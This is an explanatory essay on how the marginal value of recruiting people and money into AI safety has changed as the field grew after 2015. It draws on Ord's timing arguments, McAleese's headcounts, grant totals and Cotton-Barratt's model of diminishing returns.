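# The marginal value of AI safety field-building as the field grew after 2015

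## What field-building is and why early work was thought especially valuable

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes technical work, such as finding ways to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended, and work on law, institutions and relations between states. People in the field call this direct work. Field-building, which some sources call capacity-building, is recruiting, training, connecting and funding people to do direct work. For example, testing whether a chatbot misleads its users is direct work, while running a course that introduces future researchers to that problem is field-building.

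Field-building takes several forms. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, has trained more than 6,000 people since 2022, according to the Longterm Wiki, a secondary reference site. Research fellowships go further and place newcomers with a mentor for some months of research. Grants can also build the field. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small non-profit in Boston, ran an open grant competition that invited proposals for summer schools for graduate students as well as research. Occasionally someone sets out to found a whole subfield. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and not knowing what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", which hundreds of people now practise.

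Field-building overlaps with direct work. A professor who supervises a doctoral student on a safety project is doing both, and a good paper can attract people whom no recruiter reached. The estimate in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* includes researchers, engineers and other staff working on technical safety and strategy, but excludes people still acquiring the skills for such a job. Headcounts made this way reflect the results of field-building only after a delay, because graduates of a training programme are not counted until they find a post.

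### Marginal value and neglectedness

Whether another programme is worth its cost depends on its marginal value, which is the good done by one more person, programme or dollar, given what is already there. Marginal value is easy to confuse with average value. Suppose one lifeguard on a beach prevents eight drownings a summer, a second prevents four more, and a third prevents one more. On average, each prevents a little over four. A town council that used this average to decide whether to hire a fourth would expect to prevent about four more drownings, when the fourth lifeguard would probably prevent fewer than one.

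Marginal value can rise as people are added. A second paramedic adds more than the first when the job is carrying a stretcher, because one person cannot do it alone. The value of hiring someone is also different from the value of the work that person does, because marginal value is always measured against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the person, programme or grant in question. If a town hires a third lifeguard but would otherwise have hired another applicant who swims just as well, the successful applicant has added very little by taking the job.

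Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Effective altruists want to know the marginal value of work on different problems but can seldom measure it, so they use rough indicators: how large a problem is, how much progress extra effort would bring, and how neglected it is, meaning how few resources it receives relative to its size. They consider neglectedness because the best opportunities are probably still open where few people work.

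In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, applied the test to AI. Its post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* described the cause as "highly neglected in important respects". Many people worked on AI but few worked on its dangers, so the verdict depends on whom one counts. Treating neglect as a reason to join a field also assumes that returns fall as people join. That assumption can fail in a very small field, where the next person may achieve little until a colleague arrives.

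### Ord's five effects

Neglectedness does not account for when work is done. Toby Ord, then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, which studied existential risks (threats to humanity's survival and long-term prospects), considered timing in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asked how much the value of an hour's work against such a risk depends on the year it is done, and found five effects that bear on the answer.

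Nearsightedness alone favours late work, because the further off a danger is, the less anyone can tell about what form it will take or what would help against it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later find that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, or that regulation mattered more than research. Even if she chose correctly, her effort might be wasted because mainstream AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have done more good by doing her decade of work later, when she knew more.

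Course-setting, by contrast, favours early work, because a correction helps more the sooner it comes. Ord's example is a group of effective altruists who build up specialists in one risk when they should be building up labour that can be used wherever it turns out to matter. The gain is roughly the improvement in each year of labour, multiplied by the years of labour still to come. In a growing field, most of those years lie well ahead, which slightly weakens the case for hurry, because a correction that comes five years late misses only the small early workforce. Much of the urgency must then come from how hard it is to redirect a field once it has grown, which Ord does not discuss.

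Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or an organisation can do, provided they need little upkeep. A university degree is worth more early in a career, when more working years remain to use it. Ord also includes better time management and political influence. For an organisation or a movement, he singles out anything that makes it less likely to collapse or cut off its own potential to grow.

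Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. The simplest way is to invest money in a bank or the stock market, where it earns a few per cent a year after inflation, so an hour's earnings buy two hours of someone's labour after two or three decades. Movement-building can return far more, because some of the people it brings in will recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of it "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later work. Over the 25 to 35 years he was considering, a hundredfold return requires compound growth of about 14 to 20 per cent a year, which fits the double-digit rate he expected.

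The case for early field-building also depends on growth that lasts. At 20 per cent a year, one hour of work becomes about six after ten years, but the compounding ends there if everyone who was easy to persuade has joined by then. Ord foresaw such a plateau. He suggested that growth which soon levels off is better understood as self-improvement, like that of an organisation which could once raise $10,000 a year and can now raise $1,000,000. If a movement would have reached the same plateau anyway, a recruiter who speeds it up brings members in earlier without adding to their final number, so the only benefit is the extra years they put in. Ord also warned that a movement can grow too fast, dilute itself, lose its core values or fall apart.

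Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done in order. Builders cannot start on the tenth storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth. Deep research may be similar, in which case a hundred people in the last year could not replace ten people over ten years. This favours starting some research early. Ord was least sure of this effect. He cited *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic book on why adding programmers to a software project does not speed it up in proportion, but the business examples he knew of ran over a couple of years at most, so they give little support for starting decades ahead.

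### Meta-level work first

Ord therefore concluded that people concerned about existential risk should put more into what he called meta-level work (course-setting, self-improvement and growth) over the following decade. Research on specific risks should take a larger share in the decades after that. Not knowing what a future risk will look like is less of a problem for gathering money, influence and committed supporters than for doing research, because people can still redirect those resources once the danger is clear. He thought career advice should also shift over time, from movement-building and course-setting to building up flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

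The order depends on a belief about how much time there was. Ord cited a recent FHI survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For a subgroup of leading AI researchers, the date was 2050. Someone who expected the danger much sooner could accept all five of Ord's effects and still reject the order.

He also estimated roughly that specific research done immediately could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or on improving direction could produce ten times as much value. He called both figures "quite plausible" but did not derive them from data, and he asked for quantitative models. He also did not say what the second figure is ten times greater than, so the two cannot be multiplied to show that recruiting in 2014 was a hundred times as valuable as research.

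Ord allowed that some early research could be worthwhile. It could show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to take it up, and a movement that stayed abstract for years would struggle to keep its members and donors. In each of these cases, the research is valuable because of its effect on the field. Ord later added to the essay an argument for early research that doesn't depend on field-building, which came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher on existential risk. Nobody knows when the danger will come. The workforce is likely to grow every year, and each further unit of labour probably reduces the risk by less than the one before. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so an extra hour of direct work will make more difference than it would in a world that had decades to prepare. The value of that hour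 therefore depends on the amount of labour as well as the date. Ord accepted that this effect could be large.

### The field in 2015

Ord and Cotton-Barratt had a tiny workforce in mind. In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at two institutes, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them. FHI worked mostly on broad strategy, while MIRI pursued a mathematical programme that paid little attention to deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI systems that followed. The estimate covers only groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, so it leaves out computer scientists whose work on verifying software might have helped. Individual grants and staffing plans also show how small the field was.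 In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced two grants totalling $58,010, enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016, and its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* names one member of staff who would work on it full-time.

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, that brought these few people together with prominent AI researchers, economists and lawyers. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists the founders of DeepMind among the organisers and Ord among the participants. An open letter published that month and signed by leading researchers in universities and industry called for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research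 to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the first round drew nearly 300 applicants and awarded about $7 million to 37 teams. That sum was roughly twice what AI Impacts estimates the whole field spent that year. The projects included work on teaching machines human preferences, the economic effects of AI and the control of autonomous weapons.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to this round. Musk's share was capped at $6 million, so Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the extra proposals would otherwise have won money from the competition. It thought it fairly likely that some would have found other funders, but this did not concern it much because it wanted to build the field as well as fund the projects. This was the first competition to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety, and Open Philanthropy did not want able applicants to get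 discouraged and drop the subject.

However, Open Philanthropy's August 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same main title as the later post, had raised the concern that others might do the most important work once the risks came closer, making the early efforts redundant. This is Ord's point about nearsightedness. Part of Open Philanthropy's reply was that building and shaping the field could still have consequences decades later.

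### When the field is no longer small

Ord's essay is mostly about timing. In 2014 it was early and the field was small, but the field has since grown, while more than a decade may remain before AI transforms the world. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, and Ord's present median estimate for world-transforming AI is 2038. The value of self-improvement and serial depth depends mainly on the time left. The value of growth depends on how many suitable people have yet to join, and every successful recruiter reduces that number unless the pool widens. The effect of field size on course-setting is less clear, because a large field has more labour to steer but also more people already trying to steer it.

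People disagree about how the first decade went. In 2026 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum again recommended the essay to readers and asked whether the movement should have put more into funding, power, general skills and community. One reader replied that good efforts to grow the movement had several times lost talent and resources to other work. In Forethought's newsletter, Ord still lists founding a research field and training students among the projects that can be worth doing even if they take years to produce results. But he also expects safety to become less neglected, which he counts as a reason to do direct work now. If early field-building was especially valuable because the field was small, how much is one more recruit, programme or dollar worth once the field has grown?

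## How much the field has grown in people and money

### People

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. His 2025 estimate was about 1,100. Over those three years, technical research grew from about 300 to 600 FTEs, and non-technical work, such as policy, grew from about 100 to 500. If both estimates are right, the field grew by about 40 per cent a year, with 26 per cent on the technical side and 71 per cent on the non-technical side.

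McAleese started from organisations rather than people. He used Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find groups that work on AI safety, and noted when each one began. He then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and estimated each group's full-time equivalents (FTEs) by what he calls an intuitive guess. The first edition of his 2025 list has 70 technical organisations, including three that had closed, with 645 FTEs, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489. Apart Research, which organises research hackathons, appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A later edition has slightly different totals, with 604 FTEs at active technical organisations, compared with 620 in the first.

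McAleese also estimated how fast the field had grown since 2010. He had no staff numbers for most of those years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. For example, all 30 of the technical FTEs listed for Google DeepMind, which began in 2010, count towards the 2010 total. The method gives about 50 FTEs for 2015. One researcher who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. An exponential curve fits the technical data best, with annual growth of 21 per cent in FTEs and 24 per cent in organisations. The real rate was probably higher, because inflated early totals make growth look slower. For non-technical work, a straight line fits well, although growth picked up around 2023.

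The fivefold rise in non-technical work is the least reliable part of the comparison, because McAleese seems to have counted more generously the second time. Commenters on his earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), said that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, had well under ten safety-focused researchers. They also questioned some of the five people he might have counted at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. His 2025 list has 20 FTEs at the think tank and 25 at Leverhulme. A Leverhulme staff member replied that perhaps a quarter of the work there concerned the governance of transformative AI.

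The founding dates on the list support the same conclusion. About 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs are at organisations or teams that began in 2023 or later, such as the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted about 100 non-technical workers in total. Some of those organisations grew, but their combined non-technical staff is unlikely to have nearly tripled in three years.

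Most of McAleese's critics, however, thought his 2025 total was too low. One commenter wrote that it left out dozens of organisations doing at least some AI safety work. A researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that the center had 18 full-time equivalent technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed. He added that the list omitted many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. He thought McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations, who are fewer than the people working on AI safety, and McAleese agreed.

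Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen between 2022 and 2025, and that he may have kept finding people who had already been in the field for some time. If that pattern holds, the real figure for 2025 is 50 to 100 per cent higher than the technical count, or between 900 and 1,200. But much of the revision came from the assumption that staff numbers were constant, and that part does not indicate how many people are missing from the count now.

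A doubling of technical staff between 2022 and 2025 is easier to believe than the near-tripling of the whole field, because both technical counts probably missed the same kinds of people. For governance, one check that does not depend on the list is the number of researchers who tagged themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar. McAleese found 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. Tags are easy to add, and a fashionable subject attracts them, but many more people clearly wanted the label in 2025.

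### Money

AI Impacts estimated AI safety spending at $1.75 million in 2014 and about $9 million in 2017. Later estimates cover different sets of funders. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019 (cited in McAleese 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*). Ord estimated spending of $10 million to $50 million in 2020.

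For 2023, McAleese went through the grant databases himself and found about $80 million in grants: about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. The total excludes smaller donors, universities and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

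It also leaves out money that an organisation has received but not spent. In 2021 FLI received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, far more than all other AI safety funding that year. McAleese left it off his chart, and FLI's grantmaking has not reached that scale. Its published grants for 2025 total $7.08 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects.

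Growth since 2023 has been much faster. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grantmaker committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it committed $352 million in August alone, and by September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year. Part of the increase from Open Philanthropy's $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 comes from a change of definition, because McAleese counted only grants for AI safety research aimed at risks from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's figures from 2024 onwards use a single definition, under which its annual commitments are on track to grow about sixfold in two years.

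Manifund lists a higher figure for Coefficient Giving in 2025, $409 million, but this is not for AI alone. The grantmaker's AI fund accounts for $324.3 million and a second fund for $85.0 million. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the second fund supports work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Some of its $85.0 million still helps AI safety, since it focuses mainly on AI and engineered pandemics.

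The public database is also incomplete. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) pointed out that up to half of Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks might have been missing from it at the time. For AI, Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million is better, although it may leave out some policy work, which its description does not mention.

The $1 billion for 2026 seems to be for AI alone. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, writes that Coefficient Giving expects to move about that much "in AI grantmaking" from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million for the year so far. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, gives a total for 2025 similar to the $1 billion, but that total covers every cause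 Coefficient Giving supports. Comparing the two would therefore give the false impression that its AI funding stayed flat.

The rows of Manifund's November 2026 edition add up to about $566 million for 2025, or $508 million with $351 million for Coefficient Giving instead of $409 million. The total should be slightly lower still, because *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86 per cent of SFF's 2025 grants went to AI. That estimate is based on a quick look at the website of each of the 89 organisations SFF recommended.

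The expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, but this total is less certain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats and AI's effects on young people, but by 1 November it had not published a list. The total also includes $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Longview once said it aimed to direct that amount to grantees, on a page it has since taken down. An earlier 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed $350 million for Longview and $30 million for SFF, compared with $200 million and $64 million in the November edition. Manifund also warns that some money appears in two rows, because funders give to each other.

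| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Fewer than 100 people | People working on how to make AI safe | 80,000 Hours, quoted by Leech |
| 2022 | About 400 FTEs | Estimated staff at known AI safety organisations | McAleese |
| 2025 | About 1,100 FTEs | The same, with a longer list that includes new government bodies | McAleese |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by two institutes | AI Impacts |
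| 2017 | About $9 million | Spending by groups working explicitly on AI safety | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by effective altruists | 80,000 Hours, cited by McAleese |
| 2023 | About $80 million | AI safety grants from three large funds | Sum of figures from McAleese |
| 2024 | $168 million | One funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
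| 2025 | $351 million | The same | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $500 million to $570 million | Grants from all listed funders, with some double-counting | Sum of figures from Manifund, with and without the corrections above |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | One funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion (expected) | Grants from all listed funders, with some double-counting | Sum of figures from Manifund |

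A year's grant total can include money that organisations will spend over several years. Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The grantmaker also reports recent grants of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The organisations will spend much of this money in 2027 or later. Large multi-year grants can therefore make funding appear to rise sharply one year and collapse the next, and McAleese noticed the same unevenness in the older data.

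Most of the money still comes from Coefficient Giving, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the 2025 total and a little over half of the expected total for 2026. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of SFF's main 2026 round. If the couple stopped funding the field, it could lose in a year most of what it has gained since 2023.

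Between 2017 and 2025, the number of people in the field rose more than tenfold and funding rose more than fiftyfold. Funding per worker rose from somewhat more than $90,000 to about $450,000. These figures are not salaries, since part of the money pays for computing power and training programmes, and governments and companies employ many of the workers on McAleese's list. But the difference in growth is so large that an extra dollar and an extra recruit have probably not lost value at the same rate.

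### Who counts as working on AI safety

Counts of the people working in AI safety can differ by a factor of twenty depending on who is included. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, collected several lists of people in the field. Ninety-four people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, since late 2018, and he knew of 37 who worked on safety full-time. A review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers. One database had 778 names, though many of them were inactive or worked on other risks.

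Leech thought even the longer lists left out most of the relevant work. They included people at places such as FHI, MIRI and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI, but not academics who, for reasons unrelated to existential risk, study why AI systems fail or how they work internally. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so even if only a small fraction did relevant work, they could match everyone working explicitly on AI safety.

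To find that fraction he split academic AI into capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful, and short-term safety research, which makes existing systems more reliable. Some capabilities research also helps with short-term safety, and some short-term safety research also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. The relevant fraction is then

(capabilities share × overlap with short-term safety × overlap with long-term safety) + (short-term safety share × overlap with long-term safety).

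Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of academic AI is capabilities research and 5 per cent is short-term safety, and that 5 per cent of the capabilities research also helps with short-term safety. Work that helps with short-term safety is then 9 per cent of the total. If a tenth of that carries over to the long-term problem, the share is 0.9 per cent, or 810 people out of 90,000. Leech assumed that adjacent work was 80 per cent less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of about 160 people. If only 1 per cent of short-term work carries over, the equivalent is about 16 people. Leech had little confidence in his inputs and claimed only that academics probably contributed on at least the same order of magnitude as the explicit field.

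One researcher who replied gave Leech about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right. He thought the core problems need people deliberately trying to solve them, and that the explicit field did something like 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. He also argued that Leech's own examples counted against him. Leech had named nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. He had then named two results from explicit safety work in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones he had come across. Another reply compared the argument to saying that animal welfare is well-resourced because universities are full of people who study animals.

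The zoology comparison is weaker now than it was in 2020, when much of the explicit field worked on theory for systems that did not exist yet. In McAleese's 2025 list, the largest technical categories are general empirical research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally. Academics who study the same models for reasons other than safety are now more likely to produce something a safety researcher can use, though nobody has measured how much more likely. McAleese's estimate of what academic funding added to AI safety is also very uncertain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million a year, with a best guess of about $1 million in a normal year.

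Counting adjacent academics makes the field larger but can make its percentage growth smaller. If their work was equivalent to that of 500 full-time safety workers in both 2022 and 2025, the field would have grown from 900 to 1,600, which is less than a doubling. A recruit in 2022 would have joined a more crowded field than the official count suggests, and joining in 2025 instead would have reduced the marginal value of their work by less.

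### Safety's share of AI

Leech did not think his estimate made AI safety much less of a priority. He wrote that even the enlarged field was extremely small relative to investment in capabilities. Company staff numbers from 2023 support this. McAleese found 1,722 employees at DeepMind, 1,268 at OpenAI and 164 at Anthropic, and estimated that the safety teams had 5 to 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic. Safety teams therefore made up between 0.6 and 2.5 per cent of the three companies' combined staff, and between 6 and 24 per cent of Anthropic's. The staff totals include lawyers and salespeople, so safety's share of research staff was higher. McAleese had counted roughly 300 technical safety workers worldwide in 2022, about a tenth of the three companies' combined staff.

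The gap in money was wider. By January 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had raised more than $18 billion between them, according to McAleese, while Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety in total. Including other safety funders would still leave safety spending far below what the two companies had raised.

It is harder to tell whether safety's share has been rising or falling. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, or nearly 80 per cent a year. The number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, or about 41 per cent a year. Technical safety staff grew by 26 per cent a year between McAleese's two counts. If the number of capabilities researchers grew as fast as the number of papers, 10 safety researchers for every 1,000 capabilities researchers would become about 7 after three years, even though the number of safety researchers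 had doubled. With non-technical workers included, the safety field grew by about 40 per cent a year, which roughly matches the growth in papers but is slower than OpenAI's.

Safety's share of spending may now be starting to rise. If grants more than triple in 2026, that share will grow unless spending on capabilities more than triples too. Frontier AI companies also have more to spend, and Coefficient Giving cites their unprecedented revenue growth as one of its reasons for hurrying.

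The field's 1,100 people also look like very few compared with other causes. Britain alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023, though most of them are not in research. McAleese replied to a similar comparison that the right size for a field is hard to judge from other projects, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of universal gravitation took one. He thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem.

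How much a falling share matters depends on the work. Companies release new models that need testing, and ten evaluators who can properly examine two models a year cannot examine six. Their workload grows with capabilities research, so another evaluator could be worth more in 2026 than in 2020 even though the field is larger. By contrast, a proof that a training method is safe holds however many engineers the companies hire, so the value of another mathematician working on one depends mostly on how many others already are.

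## How marginal value changes with the size of a field

A mathematician who joins ten others trying to prove that a training method is safe will probably add less than the tenth did. How much less depends on how hard the remaining work is compared with what the first ten have done. Cotton-Barratt (2014) introduced a series of essays on how to estimate this in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*. His answer was that each doubling of a field's resources tends to produce the same benefit. Growing from 100 people to 200 would then do only as much good as growing from 50 to 100, though it takes twice as many new people.

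### Logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt began with a single problem of unknown difficulty, such as building a fusion reactor that makes economic sense. He assumed that effort achieves nothing until it reaches some total, and that it then solves the problem completely. Nobody knows this total even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it lies somewhere between x and y units of work, and that every doubling within this range is equally likely to contain it. The chance that z units are enough is then

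ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that one further unit makes the difference is 1/z divided by ln(y/x), so it halves whenever the amount of work already done doubles.

For example, suppose a problem could take anything from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, and each doubling of effort in that range has the same chance of solving it, about 10 per cent. As estimated before any work starts, the chance that one more researcher-year will solve it is 0.014 per cent after 1,000 researcher-years and 0.0014 per cent after 10,000. Once people know that the work so far has failed, they can rule out the easier possibilities, so their estimate is higher. It also falls only fivefold, from 0.022 per cent after 1,000 researcher-years to 0.0043 per cent after 10,000.

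Cotton-Barratt reached the same result for a research field with many problems by assuming that their difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not more valuable on average, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. Suppose a field has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 years each and ten that take 100. If people start with the easiest, they spend 10 researcher-years on the first batch, 100 on the next and 1,000 on the last. Each batch brings the same benefit, so a year spent on the last does a hundredth as much good as a year spent on the first.

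Researchers seldom know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which they know nothing about difficulty and work on every problem at once. His spreadsheet had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of another unit fell about fourfold, compared with fivefold under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. The decline was slower because each solved problem freed effort for the rest. He doubted that real fields behave like this, since more work usually raises more questions. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* also pictured a field branching as it grows, but added that a hard problem outside the field's main interests would still need people dedicated to it.

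This argument depends heavily on the assumption that problems vary widely in difficulty. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that modelling people as picking the low-hanging fruit first largely "assumes the conclusion". If the problems in AI safety were all about equally hard, returns would hardly diminish until people began to run out of problems. The best reason to expect a wide range of difficulty is that, as Cotton-Barratt notes, some sciences have needed exponentially growing resources to keep up a steady flow of discoveries.

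### The 1/N rule

If returns are logarithmic, the total value of a field of N people is k ln N, where k is a constant that reflects how much good the field can do, and one more person adds about k/N. McAleese estimates that AI safety had about 50 people in 2015 and 1,100 in 2025, though the estimates for the early years are probably too high. On these figures, one more person added about k/50 in 2015 and k/1,100 in 2025, which is 22 times less. But doubling the field adds about 0.69k at any size, so the 1,100 people who would take it from 1,100 to 2,200 would together add as much as the 50 who took it from 50 to 100.

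Strictly, Cotton-Barratt's rule concerns all the work done so far, not the number of people working now. In a field that grows by a steady percentage each year, the two rise in proportion, so the ratio is 22 whichever is used. If the number of people in AI safety stopped growing, work would still accumulate, so the value of adding another person would keep falling.

The result depends on the accuracy of the headcount. If the field had 30 people in 2015, as one researcher remembered, a newcomer's value fell 37-fold. If academics working on related questions were equivalent to another 500 safety workers in both years, it fell less than threefold, from k/550 to k/1,600. An estimate can leave out the academics only if it also leaves out the problems they are helping to solve. *ITN 201*, a 2025 guide to rough estimates of this kind, warns against defining a problem broadly when judging its importance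 and narrowly when adding up the resources it receives. An estimate that credits a newcomer with reducing every danger from AI should count everyone who works on any of those dangers.

The value of an additional person may also fall more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whose work Cotton-Barratt cites, found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. With square-root returns, one more person is worth 4.7 times less in a field of 1,100 people than in a field of 50, and each doubling of the field is worth about 40 per cent more than the previous doubling. But it is unclear how closely the number of first-rate contributors tracks a field's progress.

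### Dividing impact by headcount

Dividing a guess at how much the whole AI safety field reduces the risk by the number of people in it gives the average value of a career in the field, not the marginal value.

Suppose the field's 1,100 people together lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an average of about 0.009 points per person. If total value is k ln N, where N is the number of people, one more person adds about 0.0013 points, a seventh of the average. The ratio of average to marginal value is ln N, so it rises from 3.9 at 50 people to 7 at 1,100. Under this model, the average falls 12-fold over the decade, which understates the 22-fold fall in the value of a newcomer. The exact ratios depend on the assumption that a field of one person achieves nothing. With square-root returns, the average is twice the marginal value at every size.

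Cotton-Barratt also connects the error to timing. The average would be the right measure if nobody could later do the research that people skip today. In a growing field somebody usually will, so a newcomer mostly makes progress happen sooner, and the value of their work depends on how much further along the field is at each later date because of it.

None of this determines k. Without it, the rule gives the value of a recruit in 2025 relative to one in 2015, but does not show whether either is worth the cost. In some fields, k can be estimated from past progress. Cotton-Barratt uses the example of medical research, supposing that investment grows by 3 per cent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3 per cent increase in resources then adds 0.6 months of healthy life, and a doubling adds about 14 months. AI safety has no measure of output comparable to life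 expectancy.

Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, suggests a rough way to bound tractability. His baseline is a problem for which each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent. A problem ten times harder would need a thousandfold increase in resources to solve a tenth of it, and he thinks most problems that are solvable at all are easier than that. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times easier than the baseline, which is rare among problems still worth working on. At his baseline, one more person solves about 0.3 per cent of the problem in a field of 50 and 0.013 per cent in a field of 1,100. Solving 0.013 per cent could still justify a career if the problem threatens everyone alive. The 22-fold fall in value is therefore a good reason to compare AI safety with other causes again, but it does not settle the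 comparison.

### Adding people and adding percentages

The value of a field-building programme is the number of people it adds multiplied by the value of each. If it adds the same number every year, its value falls as each recruit becomes less valuable. But a programme that adds 2 per cent to the field is worth about 0.02k whether the field has 50 people or 1,100, because the larger number of recruits exactly offsets the lower value of each.

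| Addition | Value in a field of 50 | Value in a field of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.02k | 0.0009k |
| 20 people | 0.34k | 0.018k |
| 2 per cent of the field | 0.02k | 0.02k |
| 100 per cent of the field | 0.69k | 0.69k |

Whether field-building has lost value depends on how much it costs to grow the field by 1%. Suppose it costs $20,000 to bring in one person who would not otherwise have joined. Growing the field by 1% then costs $10,000 when it has 50 people and $220,000 when it has 1,100. To do as much good per dollar in the larger field as in the smaller one, a programme would have to recruit each of these people for about $900.

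That is a large saving, but growth itself can produce some of it. An online course costs little more for a thousand students than for a hundred, and members of a larger field meet more people they might persuade. If every member brings in one newcomer every five years at no cost, the field grows by 20 per cent a year whatever its size. Costs can also rise, because the people who were easiest to persuade have already joined. To tell these cases apart, a programme's organisers would need to know more than its number of graduates. They would need to know how many extra people joined because of the programme, what that cost, and how large the field was at the time.

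Recruits who recruit others were central to Ord's case for early growth, but they do not change these ratios if everyone in the field recruits at the same rate. One extra person makes a field of 50 people 2 per cent larger, and a field of 1,100 people 0.09 per cent larger, in that year and every later year. Compounding raises the value of both recruits, but the early one is still worth 22 times as much for each year that follows.

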